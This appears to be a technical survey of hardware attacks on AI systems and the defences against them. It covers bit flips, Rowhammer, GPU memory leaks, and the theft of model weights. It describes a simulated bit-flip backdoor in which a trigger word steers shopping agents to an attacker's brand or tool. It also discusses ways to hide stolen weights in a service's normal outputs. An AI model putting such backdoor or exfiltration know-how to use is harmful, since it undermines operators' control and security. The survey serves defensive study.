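The damage often looks like a software bug. In one of ByteDance's cases, a GPU miscalculated a token ID, and the program crashed several lines later when it looked up a token that didn't exist. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. Some runs had sudden jumps in the loss, at different steps, and others had none.

Ma and colleagues studied the subtler effects on 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider. They trained the same model simultaneously on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on any two healthy machines. Gradient errors never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' size. The two models' training losses stayed almost identical, but their weights drifted steadily apart.

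This drift was usually harmless. When the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model, most faulty machines changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data differently would have. However, one faulty machine produced a model that scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model, because the loss jumped near the end of training and the model had no time to recover. The experiments ran on single machines, and errors might spread differently across a large cluster.

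### Why random faults are a poor guide to attacks

Natural faults usually arise in the arithmetic, and they affect important and unimportant values alike. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that most corrupted results had more than one wrong bit or were not ordinary numbers. The errors also recurred at regular intervals across groups of threads. Lei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a real GPU and traced it to a single execution unit.

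A bit-flip attacker changes a few chosen bits in stored weights, often one per weight, and the hardware then computes correctly with the corrupted values. Rakin and colleagues ruined an image classifier with 13 chosen flips, while 100 random flips hardly affected it.

A defence's average detection rate can therefore be misleading. If a check detects flips in 99% of the bits of a model with eight billion INT8 weights, it still misses them in 640 million bits, and an attacker who knows which bits those are may need only a handful. A flip in a deployed model also stays until someone reloads the weights, whereas *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that some errors fade during training because the weights keep being updated.

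### Checking a multiplication with sums

Engineers can check a matrix multiplication much faster than they can repeat it. This approach is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. Adding up the rows of the second matrix gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those two numbers gives the same sums with less work. If a fault changes the 50 in the result to 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93.

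Rounding makes this harder in practice. Models often use BF16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, for example, it can store only every fourth whole number. The two routes therefore give slightly different sums even on a healthy chip, and these rounding errors can hide a real error. Ma and colleagues tried the method on their faulty machines and concluded that it was unreliable.

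Lei and colleagues made the check work by adding up the results before the GPU rounded them. Matrix units usually multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. In tests with artificial errors of a typical size for 32-bit rounding, the improved check caught 98% and the ordinary one caught none. The ordinary check worked reliably only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. Their system, AEGIS, treats a failed check only as a suspected error. It saves the relevant row and repeats that part of the calculation when the GPU is idle.

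AEGIS slowed training by about 2.4% when it checked every matrix multiplication. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86% in production by checking only a sample of them. Other monitoring later revealed one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others.

Whole-number formats avoid the rounding problem. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents SProbe, a prototype that checks quantised models exactly and identifies which entry is wrong and by how much. It needs no threshold, so rounding cannot cause false alarms, although a fault in the checking code still could.

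None of this detects a weight that changed before the multiplication. If Rowhammer turns the 8 in the second matrix into 12, the rows of the result add up to 49 and 109, and the shorter route gives the same sums because it also uses the corrupted weight. For a deployed model, an operator could calculate the 11 and 15 once from a trusted copy and keep them. The shorter route would still give 41 and 93, and the mismatch would reveal the error. This is harder during training because the weights change at every step.

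### Doing the work twice

Training software already repeats some calculations, because recomputing intermediate results takes less memory than storing them. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the original and repeated results, which should match exactly. It detected 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance. In one, a single flipped bit in HBM that ECC had missed changed a stored intermediate value between the two calculations. If the flip had hit a weight before both calculations, the results would have matched and AEGIS would not have detected it.

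A second machine with its own copy of the weights could catch that case. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare machine that repeats a different worker's calculation at each step. With 128 equal workers, this would add less than 1% to the hardware and check each worker once every 128 steps on average. Google used spare machines in a similar way for Gemini. Meta lists the approach among its methods, but warns that it adds data traffic and requires substantial changes to the training software.

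Operators can also repeat a computation only when they see a warning sign. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious updates to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This effectively limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

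ByteDance's SDCHunter starts when engineers notice a crash or a jump in the loss. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and looks for the first difference between them. This replay runs less than 4% slower than normal training, and the job can resume within an hour. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs and detected 100% of confirmed cases, compared with 30% for the GPU maker's diagnostic tools. The 100% figure is probably circular, since the confirmed cases appear to be the same 40 GPUs. A fairer measure is its detection rate on faults that the researchers inserted themselves, which was 91%.

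ByteDance also uses a broader system, ByteRobust, to recover from hardware and software failures. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), it kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97% of the time.

Running every request on two servers would double the hardware needed for a deployed chatbot. Repeating a random 1% of requests on a second server would take only about 1% more computation and would quickly reveal a model whose accuracy had collapsed. It would probably take much longer to reveal a backdoor, because only requests that contain the trigger would give different answers.

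### Limiting values to a plausible range

Range checks take little compute because they need only a comparison for each value. If all the weights in a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and a flipped exponent bit turns one into 1,024, the software can clip it to 0.5. Meta does something similar during training by limiting the size of gradients, which can also catch invalid numbers. Meta warns that clipping can leave smaller errors behind.

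An attacker can evade a range check on weights by choosing flips that keep the weights within the range. Guo and colleagues chose such flips in their one-flip attacks on language models, though only to avoid crashes. In INT8, no flip can move a weight outside the format's range.

Limits on activations could catch some of these attacks, since a small change to a weight can cause a large error later. But language models normally produce some very large activations. If an uncorrupted model's activations sometimes reach 1,000, the limit has to be at least that high, so an attacker can raise an activation from 1 to 900 without exceeding it.

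Meta also describes recording each neuron's usual output range, which is more precise than using one limit for a whole layer. The overhead is high, so Meta suggests applying this method to only a sample of requests.

### Decoys and early exits

Some defences also exploit the way attackers search for bits to flip. NeuroPots adds decoys to an image classifier. The defender adjusts some neurons so that their weights have unusually large gradients, and monitors only those weights. If flipping a bit in an ordinary weight should raise the loss by 0.15, the same flip in a decoy with ten times the gradient should raise it by 1.5, so a gradient search will pick the decoy first.

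This saves time because the defender checks only a small part of the model. It offers little protection against an attacker who recognises the decoys and leaves them out of the search, or one who corrupts weights at random, as in *GPUHammer*.

Aegis, a 2023 defence unrelated to ByteDance's system, adds several small classifiers along the network so that different images can be classified at different layers. Many backdoor attacks change only the last layer, so if a quarter of the images reach it, an attack that always works there will succeed on only about a quarter of all images. Classifying images early also skips some computation, but the extra classifiers take up memory. Bit flips near the start of the network can still affect every classifier.

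Adding such exits to a language model would take a lot of computing resources. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for each token has about 525 million weights. Each exit would need its own version, or would have to share the original one, which the attacker may have corrupted.

### Protecting the most critical bits

If only a few bits matter, a defender might protect just those. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* against their own attack on AI agents that shop online. With 50 flips in an INT8 model, the agent chose the attacker's preferred brand for 93% to 99% of requests that contained a trigger word, such as "sneakers". A version of the attack that made agents call the attacker's preferred tool succeeded in 67% to 100% of cases. The researchers report no hardware attack, so the flips were probably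 simulated.

They then gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The defender knew exactly which bits the attack would choose and could make up to 100 of them impossible to flip.

| Model | No protection | 50 bits protected | 100 bits protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 90.8% |

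The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six models tested, because other bits worked almost as well. Guo and colleagues also found critical bits after excluding a model's most sensitive matrix. A defence for language models therefore has to cover nearly all the weights. Wang and colleagues note that most earlier defences were designed for image classifiers or for attacks that only reduce accuracy.

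### Checksums over stored weights

A checksum can cover every weight. The defender divides the weights into groups, adds up each group while the model is known to be intact, and later checks that the sums are the same. Here is a group of four INT8 weights:

| | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, −20, 7, 12 | 3 |
| One top bit flipped | −124, −20, 7, 12 | −125 |
| Two top bits flipped | −124, 108, 7, 12 | 3 |

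Any single flip changes the sum. But the two flips in the last row cancel, because one lowers a weight by 128 and the other raises a weight by 128. An attacker who knows the groups can look for such pairs, though Rowhammer must also be able to flip both bits in the required directions.

RADAR, a checksum defence for quantised image classifiers, makes these pairs harder to find by grouping weights from different parts of a layer and using a secret key. It stores only two bits of each sum, which reveal a flipped top bit but can miss smaller changes. If the 4 becomes 12, for example, the sum rises from 3 to 11, and the two stored bits stay the same. An attacker who knows this can flip more bits of lower significance instead. Storing the whole sum would reveal these smaller changes. A cryptographic hash would also detect pairs that cancel, but it takes longer to calculate.

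With 512 weights in each group, two bits per group would take up about 4 MB for a model with eight billion INT8 weights, or 0.05% of its size. Checking the whole model requires reading every weight once, which is about as much memory traffic as generating one token for a single user. A server that generates 50 tokens a second and checks its weights once a minute would lose roughly one token in 3,000. However, it could give corrupted answers for up to a minute before a check detected the corruption.

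The sums also must be stored where the attacker can't change them. An attacker who takes over the GPU's memory, as in *GPUBreach*, could edit both the weights and the sums. Keeping the sums on another machine would prevent this, but the check would also have to run on something the attacker doesn't control.

When a check fails, RADAR sets the whole group of weights to zero. An image classifier usually still works without a few hundred weights, but a language model may depend heavily on a single weight, so reloading the group from a trusted copy would be safer.

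### Reloading the model

An operator can also reload all the weights at regular intervals without checking them first. This removes every flip in the weights, including subtle ones that a test might miss. At 50 GB per second, a 140 GB model would load in about three seconds, so an hourly reload would take less than 0.1% of the server's time. If the service can't pause, the server would also need memory for a second copy.

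Reloading does not repair the weak memory cells, so the attacker can flip the same bits again. Yao and colleagues needed 66 seconds to attack one model. At that speed, an attacker would control a model that is reloaded every hour for about 98% of the time.

Frequently reloading a model can help some attackers. Coalson and colleagues could reuse the same two weak cells only because the software kept moving the model out of GPU memory and back. An operator who reloads a model after an attack should therefore move it to a different GPU and take the old one out of service until someone has tested it.

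Meta's published list of production methods doesn't include checksums over a deployed model's weights, and AEGIS and SDCHunter are designed for training. An operator worried about deliberate bit flips would have to add weight checks to the serving software.

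## What have vendors fixed, and what do they leave to operators?

Operators can check a model's weights themselves, but only GPU makers can repair flaws in their drivers, firmware and memory. Several have fixed LeftoverLocals in software, at least on some devices. For Rowhammer, NVIDIA has mostly advised customers to change their settings. Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks on the memory bus outside the scope of their processors' protections.

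### Software fixes for LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals, the leak of local memory between programs, to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. The vendors asked for more time than planned, and CERT/CC published the flaw on 16 January 2024. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe what each vendor had done by then. The AMD entry also includes its later changes.

| Company | What it changed | What stayed exposed |
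|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips; a third-generation iPad Air no longer leaked when retested | A MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked on 10 January 2024 |
| AMD | Nothing by January 2024; an optional operating mode from May 2024 | Any GPU on which nobody has switched the mode on |
| Qualcomm | Released firmware 2.07 for some devices | Possibly other devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix to its customers in December 2023 | Probably devices whose makers had not passed the fix on |
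| Google | Added fixes for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS on 16 January 2024 | Chromebooks without the update |

Apple first replied three days before publication and did not tell the researchers which older devices it had patched, so owners of older devices could not easily find out whether theirs were safe.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode, which an administrator has to switch on, that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD does not mention clearing local memory, where LeftoverLocals found leaked data. The omission may be loose wording, because AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin about a separate leak, describes the mode in the same words.

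AMD expects the slowdown to depend on how many programs would otherwise run at the same time. If four programs each need a quarter of the GPU, running them one at a time could cut throughput to a quarter. The slowdown would therefore be largest on shared GPUs, where the fix is most needed. A server that runs a single model would lose only the time needed for clearing.

The mode also took a long time to reach some products. AMD released it for the MI300X, a data-centre GPU, in May 2024. The Windows driver for the RX 7900 XT, the card used in the chatbot demonstration, came out in June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public. As of July 2025, AMD planned to release the Windows driver for its RX 5000 and 6000 cards that October.

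For some older cards, AMD tells Linux users to contact their distribution's provider. Red Hat, one such provider, opened a record of the flaw in December 2023 (Keshri, 2023, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*). The record still had the status "new" in September 2025, although that may only mean that nobody had updated it.

The leak violated the specification of Vulkan, a common GPU programming interface. If the operating system guarantees that one program can't see another's memory, the specification requires Vulkan drivers to preserve that guarantee. But Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no standard set of tests that would have revealed the leak. Khronos, the industry group behind Vulkan and OpenCL, said it was looking into changes to its specifications and conformance tests.

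### NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer

NVIDIA published its first notice about GPU Rowhammer on 9 July 2025, in response to GPUHammer, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that the notice listed Volta, Turing and Blackwell products as affected. The GPUHammer researchers had flipped bits only on an RTX A6000, so the list more likely shows which products NVIDIA recommended ECC for than which ones the attack worked on.

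AMD also pointed to ECC in its December 2025 response to GPUHammer. It listed its products with GDDR6 memory but did not say whether anyone had tested them for bit flips.

The GPUBreach researchers told NVIDIA, Google, AWS and Microsoft in November 2025 that they could take over the host computer, according to *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) in the Russian magazine Хакер. NVIDIA said it might update its notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, which seems to be the only public reaction from a cloud company.

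Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and also informed the three cloud companies. At NVIDIA's request, they kept the attack secret until 25 August. NVIDIA issued its new notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, which limits the GPU's access to host memory. It also tells operators to monitor memory errors, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters more. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete defence on its own.

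NVIDIA did not assign the attack a CVE number, the standard label for a security flaw, so a tool that looks for flaws by CVE number would not flag a vulnerable card.

GPUThor's code is due to be released on 15 November 2026. The GPUBreach code is already public, so attackers would then no longer have to reproduce GPUThor's more powerful hammering method from the paper, and the attack would become much easier to copy. Operators have until that date to change their settings.

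### Attacks that vendors exclude

Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks such as TEE.fail from their threat models because the attacker needs physical access to the server. That leaves prevention to whoever controls the building. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but less so for a customer who rents a protected machine because they don't trust its operator, who has physical access.

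A fix would also require new hardware, since a microcode update can't restore Intel's stronger encryption on current processors.

### What a patch can and cannot change

LeftoverLocals occurred because software did not clear the GPU's local memory. The GPU could already overwrite this memory with zeros, so a driver or firmware update could make it do so before the next program started. The vendors' main difficulties were the slowdown and the number of different devices.

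A driver can't make the weak memory cells in a customer's existing card hold their charge better, and the memory chip's own defence, TRR, is built into the chip. Replacing the card with another of the same model may not help either, because nearly all the A6000 cards that Hu and colleagues tested had weak cells.

Software could still make those cells harder to exploit. GPUBreach reached the host despite the IOMMU because of an ordinary programming error in NVIDIA's driver, which did not properly check messages from the GPU. Lin and colleagues reused that step in GPUThor, so the driver version they tested still had the flaw. Fixing it would block this route to the host but would not prevent the corruption of GPU memory.

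The driver could also keep different programs' data in separate parts of memory, or slow down programs that open the same rows unusually often. Researchers have proposed both defenses for CPUs, and Lin and colleagues think they may work on GPUs if the driver supports them.

### Settings an operator can change now

ECC uses two bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of memory, or 6.25%. On a 48 GB card, that is about 3 GB, so a model that needs 46 GB would no longer fit. GPUHammer measured a slowdown of up to 10% when running models. ECC corrects single flips, and on the A6000 it lengthened the preparation for a takeover from about a minute to four days. The Next Web reports successful takeovers with ECC on all four cards, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They rented the other three from cloud providers that did not let customers switch ECC on.

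ECC also makes it easier to crash the GPU, because an uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could cause one every 20 minutes on the A5000. Each recovery takes about 18 minutes, so the machine would be out of service almost half the time, though that is still better than letting the attacker change data unnoticed.

A GPU qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could hammer their own card to get a free new one at NVIDIA's expense.

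Computer makers often disable the IOMMU for compatibility and speed, according to Хакер. Turning it on makes a large difference in combination with ECC, because 26 of the 27 usable errors on the A6000 gave the attacker control of the host only if the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU does not protect data in the GPU's own memory, and it causes the delays that Song and colleagues used to estimate the length of a model's answers. That leak is a much smaller risk than losing control of the host.

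Operators can keep customers who don't trust each other on separate GPUs. This prevents one customer from directly corrupting another's data and stops LeftoverLocals and most of the timing attacks, but it leaves some capacity idle. It does not protect an owner who runs untrusted code, so OSG prioritizes any system where users can run their own GPU programs.

Monitoring corrected errors takes little effort and could work well against GPUThor. With ECC on, the attacker has to cause these errors for days to find weak cells, so an operator who watches the GPU's count of them has a good chance of noticing. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. GPUThor flipped up to 1,501 bits an hour on the A6000 with ECC off. If the count rose at that rate with ECC on, it could stop rising within a few hours, so a daily check of the increase might miss most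 of the attack.

Operators should also watch for memory rows that the GPU has taken out of use. The GPU does this after uncorrectable errors but not after a silent triple flip, so the only sign of the most dangerous error may be a small increase in the count of corrected errors.

### Defences in newer memory and GPUs

Attackers get past TRR because it tracks few rows and acts rarely. Refresh management lets the chip act more often. The memory controller counts how often each bank opens a row and, when a bank is unusually busy, gives the chip extra time to refresh neighbouring rows. Some GPUs with GDDR6X memory have this feature, which may be one reason GPUThor found no flips on the RTX 4090. The extra refreshes cause delays that other programs can measure, and Lin and colleagues cite a GPU attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) that used these delays.

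Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, so decoy rows can't push the hammered row out of a small tracker. On the A6000, that would mean 65,536 counters per bank. If the chip refreshed a row's neighbours after every 3,000 openings, GPUThor's 110,000 openings would trigger 36 refreshes, and a cell attacked from both sides would face at most 6,000 openings between refreshes. That is below the lowest bit-flip thresholds measured so far, which are about 8,500 openings from both sides and 12,300 from one. The Next Web describes both refresh management and per-row counting as features of future GPU memory, although some cards already have refresh management. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how much most of these defences would slow a GPU or how much storage they would need.

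Stronger ECC would correct more flips per block. To correct any two flips among $n$ bits, including $r$ check bits, a code needs

$$2^r \ge 1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

because the checks must distinguish no error, every single flip and every pair. A 16-byte block has 128 data bits, so $r$ has to be at least 14, compared with the 8 check bits that Lin and colleagues think NVIDIA uses. Rounding up to two bytes would double the memory overhead to 12.5%. Such a code could have corrected 387 of the 389 multiple flips that GPUThor produced with ECC off, leaving only the two triple flips. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a still stronger code for servers that can survive the failure of a whole memory chip.

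On-die ECC is common in newer GPUs. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, recommends moving to NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations because they have it on by default. On-die ECC makes weak cells harder to find, but attackers have flipped bits in DDR5 computer memory that has it.

Fault containment limits the damage from an uncorrectable error to the program that used the faulty data, so one customer can't crash the others. GPUs with this feature can also take a faulty memory page out of use without a full reset, and some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures. These features slow attacks that rely on uncorrectable errors but do not prevent them.

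| GPUs | Memory | On-die ECC | Fault containment | Published bit flips from a GPU program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere workstation cards, RTX A4000 to A6000 | GDDR6 | No | No | Yes |
| Ampere server GPU, A100 | HBM2e | No | Yes | None |
| Hopper server GPU, H100 | HBM3 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Blackwell | HBM3e or GDDR7 | Yes | Yes, on server models | None |

The Next Web, citing another outlet, reports that a GPUThor takeover could still work on the A100. Lin and colleagues argue more narrowly that the A100's ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, so a triple flip could get past it. Fault containment would not help, they say, because the GPU would not detect the error. They have not produced such a flip on an A100. NVIDIA says GPUThor's hammering method caused no flips on cards with HBM2e or GDDR6X, but the researchers had designed it for the GDDR6 cards.

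## Could these attacks steal a frontier model's weights?

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can have more than a hundred times as many weights as most of the models in these experiments. A thief needs nearly all of the weights to make a working copy, so whether an attack could succeed depends heavily on how fast it can read them.

A model with one trillion weights of eight bits each takes up 1 TB, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. That is an assumed size for a frontier model, but a plausible one, since the research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate in its report on securing model weights that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes.

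| Method | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Timing channel through host memory | 20 bits per second | 12,700 years |
| Timing channel over NVLink | 70.59 kilobits per second | 3.6 years |
| GPU memory read with GPUBreach | about 0.18 GB per second | 1.6 hours |
| GPU memory read over PCIe by Jain and colleagues | about 1.1 GB per second | 16 minutes |
| Fast direct read (assumed) | 10 GB per second | 100 seconds |

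The two timing channels would do even worse against a real victim, because both rates come from pairs of cooperating programs. Song and colleagues also attacked language models that were not cooperating, but learned only the length of the answers and whether the model had refused.

The assumed 10 GB per second is less than a third of what the PCIe link in Jain and colleagues' tests can carry. At that speed, reading the weights is no longer the main obstacle, but the attacker still has to get 1 TB out of the data centre unnoticed.

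### Guessing weights and copying them

Attackers who measure power, radiation or timing have recovered model architectures, and the weights of small models or parts of models. Horvath and colleagues extracted 288 weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores. Their earlier attack needed about five minutes of computing for each INT8 weight. At that rate, extracting a trillion weights would take one machine about 9.5 million years, or a million machines almost ten years. The attacker would also need a probe beside every GPU that holds part of the model.

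Failures of memory isolation are much more dangerous at this scale, because the attacker copies the weights instead of guessing them one by one. In an appendix to *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues describe copying the weights of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models, each with seven or eight billion weights, from a GPU they shared with the victim. Copying about 16 GB took a minute and a half.

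The researchers then tried to identify each copy's model family. They had recorded the mean, standard deviation and share of zeros for every layer of four known models. Comparing a copy with these records took about 15 minutes and gave a similarity score, with 1 as the maximum. All 11 versions tested scored highest against their own family, at 0.97 or above. The margin was sometimes narrow, since Mistral's weights scored 1.00 against Mistral and 0.94 against Llama 2. Fine-tuned versions scored almost the same as the originals, so the method identifies a family but not a particular version.

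Lin and colleagues did not rebuild a working model from such a copy, leaving that to future work. That step is probably not a serious obstacle, because the copy contains the actual weights, and Jain and colleagues have rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a raw memory copy.

The conditions needed to copy the weights are a bigger limitation. The victim ran on a shared RTX A6000 with ECC off. To steal a 1 TB model, the attacker would have to take over all of the 13 or more GPUs that hold it. Those GPUs would normally use HBM, and no published Rowhammer attack launched from a GPU program has worked on HBM. The experiment shows how quickly weights leak once isolation fails, but not that isolation would fail on the machines that run frontier models.

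### Hardware the owner does not control

A company that runs its model on rented machines could send the weights directly to an attacker if one of those machines presents a forged attestation like those in *TEE.fail*. The attacker then wouldn't have to extract the weights slowly.

This route matters when a model's owner relies on confidential computing to protect the weights from an operator it doesn't trust. According to Jain and colleagues, most models run without confidential computing, partly because it adds delay, so a dishonest operator usually doesn't need a hardware attack to steal the weights.

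Jain and colleagues also describe how widely companies distribute copies of their models. They tend to train models on a few tightly controlled clusters, but to serve users, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent accelerators in other companies' data centres. Every extra copy gives an attacker another target, and the attacker can choose the least protected one.

### Easier ways to steal a model

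RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It puts side channels in the same category as wiretaps and attacks on computers disconnected from other networks. For most of the 38, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used the method successfully against real digital systems, and it accepted a few on the word of several experts. The listing is therefore good evidence that attackers use side channels, but not that anyone has extracted a large model with them.

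The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how feasible side-channel attacks are. They largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

An insider, or someone with an insider's password, may be able to copy the complete, labelled weight file directly, and 1 TB fits on a portable drive. An outsider with only an ordinary account can train a new model on a frontier model's answers, which RAND calls distillation. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) say in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the resulting models usually perform much worse than the original.

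Co-tenant attacks look especially unpromising. Most timing attacks and Rowhammer require an untrusted program on the same machine, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale services typically run on dedicated machines, because the models are too big to leave room for another customer.

This is a strong reason for ordinary criminals not to bother with hardware attacks, but a weaker one for states. RAND points out that a state that has already developed a technique can reuse it at little cost, so the full development cost overstates the cost of the next theft. A state can also combine methods, for example by bribing a technician to install a recorder on a bus. In such an operation, a side channel could help by leaking a password or key that the attacker needs for the next step, even if it doesn't leak the model.

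Hardware attacks may also become relatively more attractive as companies close the easier routes to stealing weights. RAND, for example, recommends that employees work with weights through interfaces that make copying hard, since most employees never need to read the whole file.

Public cases offer little guidance. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, but doesn't say how either happened. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a count of known thefts would probably miss those by the most capable attackers.

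### Scrambling the layout

*CloakLM*, a defence by Jain and colleagues, adds PCIe traffic and scatters the model's pages in GPU memory. The added traffic is meant to slow down an attacker who copies that memory, and the scattering is meant to make the copy useless.

The slowdown is useful but modest. Copying 48 GB took about 45 seconds without the extra traffic and more than 8 minutes with it. At those rates, copying 1 TB over a single link would take nearly three hours instead of 16 minutes. A frontier model is spread over many GPUs, so an attacker who could use several links at once would need less time. The traffic also adds about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the model's loading time.

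The scrambling is harder to get around. To rebuild a model, Jain and colleagues grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Normally, more than 90% of the model's address ranges are backed by neighbouring pages, so there are few segments to arrange. *CloakLM* reduces this share to less than 3%. Even the 32 pages of 2 MB each in a 64 MB stretch can then be arranged in about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways.

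However, an attacker could look at what the pages contain instead of trying every order. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that layers have recognisable statistics, which might help sort the pages. If the company had adapted a public model, the attacker could compare each page with the original and put most of them back in place. Jain and colleagues don't report testing either approach, but they assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, which makes their result more convincing.

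*CloakLM* would also do little against GPUBreach. An attacker who can read all of a GPU's memory can read its page tables, which record the correct order of the pages. Jain and colleagues exclude from their threat model attackers who can read these mappings or have compromised the host. They aim to make rebuilding a model at least as much work as training an equivalent one, and don't claim to make theft impossible.

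### Limiting what leaves the data centre

An attacker with a copy of the weights inside a data centre may have to send it out over the network. Brown and colleagues consider one who hides it in the model's normal answers to fake or hijacked accounts. The number of days this takes is

$$T = \frac{M}{c\,E\,N\,s},$$

where $M$ is the model's size, $c$ is how many times smaller compression makes it, $E$ is the amount of data each account receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts, and $s$ is the share of that data the attacker can use. If the defender has a probability $p$ of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$.

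Suppose an attacker has 10,000 accounts that each receive 10 MB a day, mostly images and sound, and can use a tenth of that data to carry weights. That gives 10 GB a day, so stealing 1 TB of weights takes 100 days. If the chance of detection is 1% per day, the attacker has a 37% chance of finishing undetected. If compression makes the model seven times smaller, the transfer takes about two weeks and the chance of success rises to 87%.

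Brown and colleagues show why such compression is plausible. Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list, then retrained the model. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and after retraining its MMLU accuracy was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights retrained in the same way did no better than guessing, so the compressed copy had preserved information from the original model.

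The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, and starting from eight bits it is only 7-fold. Our 1 TB model would shrink to about 144 GB. The paper's higher figures, up to 100-fold, are less certain. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights seemed to tolerate extreme compression, but the evidence is how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well a repaired model answered questions.

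The most direct defence is to limit outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have sent out more than 10 GB of weights, whichever attack they used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it still holds if the attacker goes undetected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says Anthropic already limits outgoing data, and suggests blocking any message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

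The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output its users need, which isn't always true of a busy service. If a million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 30 GB daily, and the compressed model would fit into five days of that traffic. An attacker who took over all of the traffic would be noticed at once, while one who could use only 1% of it would need about 16 months.

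Companies can tighten the limit by compressing the text they send, because ordinary language compresses far better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply to the user. This would allow a much lower limit for the model most worth stealing.

A network limit can't stop someone who records the weights on their own equipment and carries it out of the building, and it doesn't help if the owner has sent the weights to a machine with a forged attestation. In those cases, Brown and colleagues' preferred defence may still help to trace the theft, though it can't prevent it. They hide a watermark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy.

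### Smaller secrets

An attacker may settle for something much smaller than the full model. The sizes below are illustrative, and the last column assumes the attacker can use all of a 1 GB daily limit on outgoing data.

| Secret | Size | At 20 bits per second | Under the 1 GB limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 13 seconds | Less than a second |
| Hidden prompt or description of the architecture | 10 kB | 67 minutes | About a second |
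| Adapter for a public model | 200 MB | 2.5 years | 5 hours |
| Full model | 1 TB | 12,700 years | 2.7 years |

Slow channels and limits on outgoing data do little to protect the secrets in the first two rows. The 20-bit channel requires a cooperating program that already has the secret, but Song and colleagues note that it could pass on a key.

An architecture is hard to keep secret by technical means because, as RAND points out, many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. In a later report, RAND lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind how companies design and train models, and judges these ideas harder to protect than weights.

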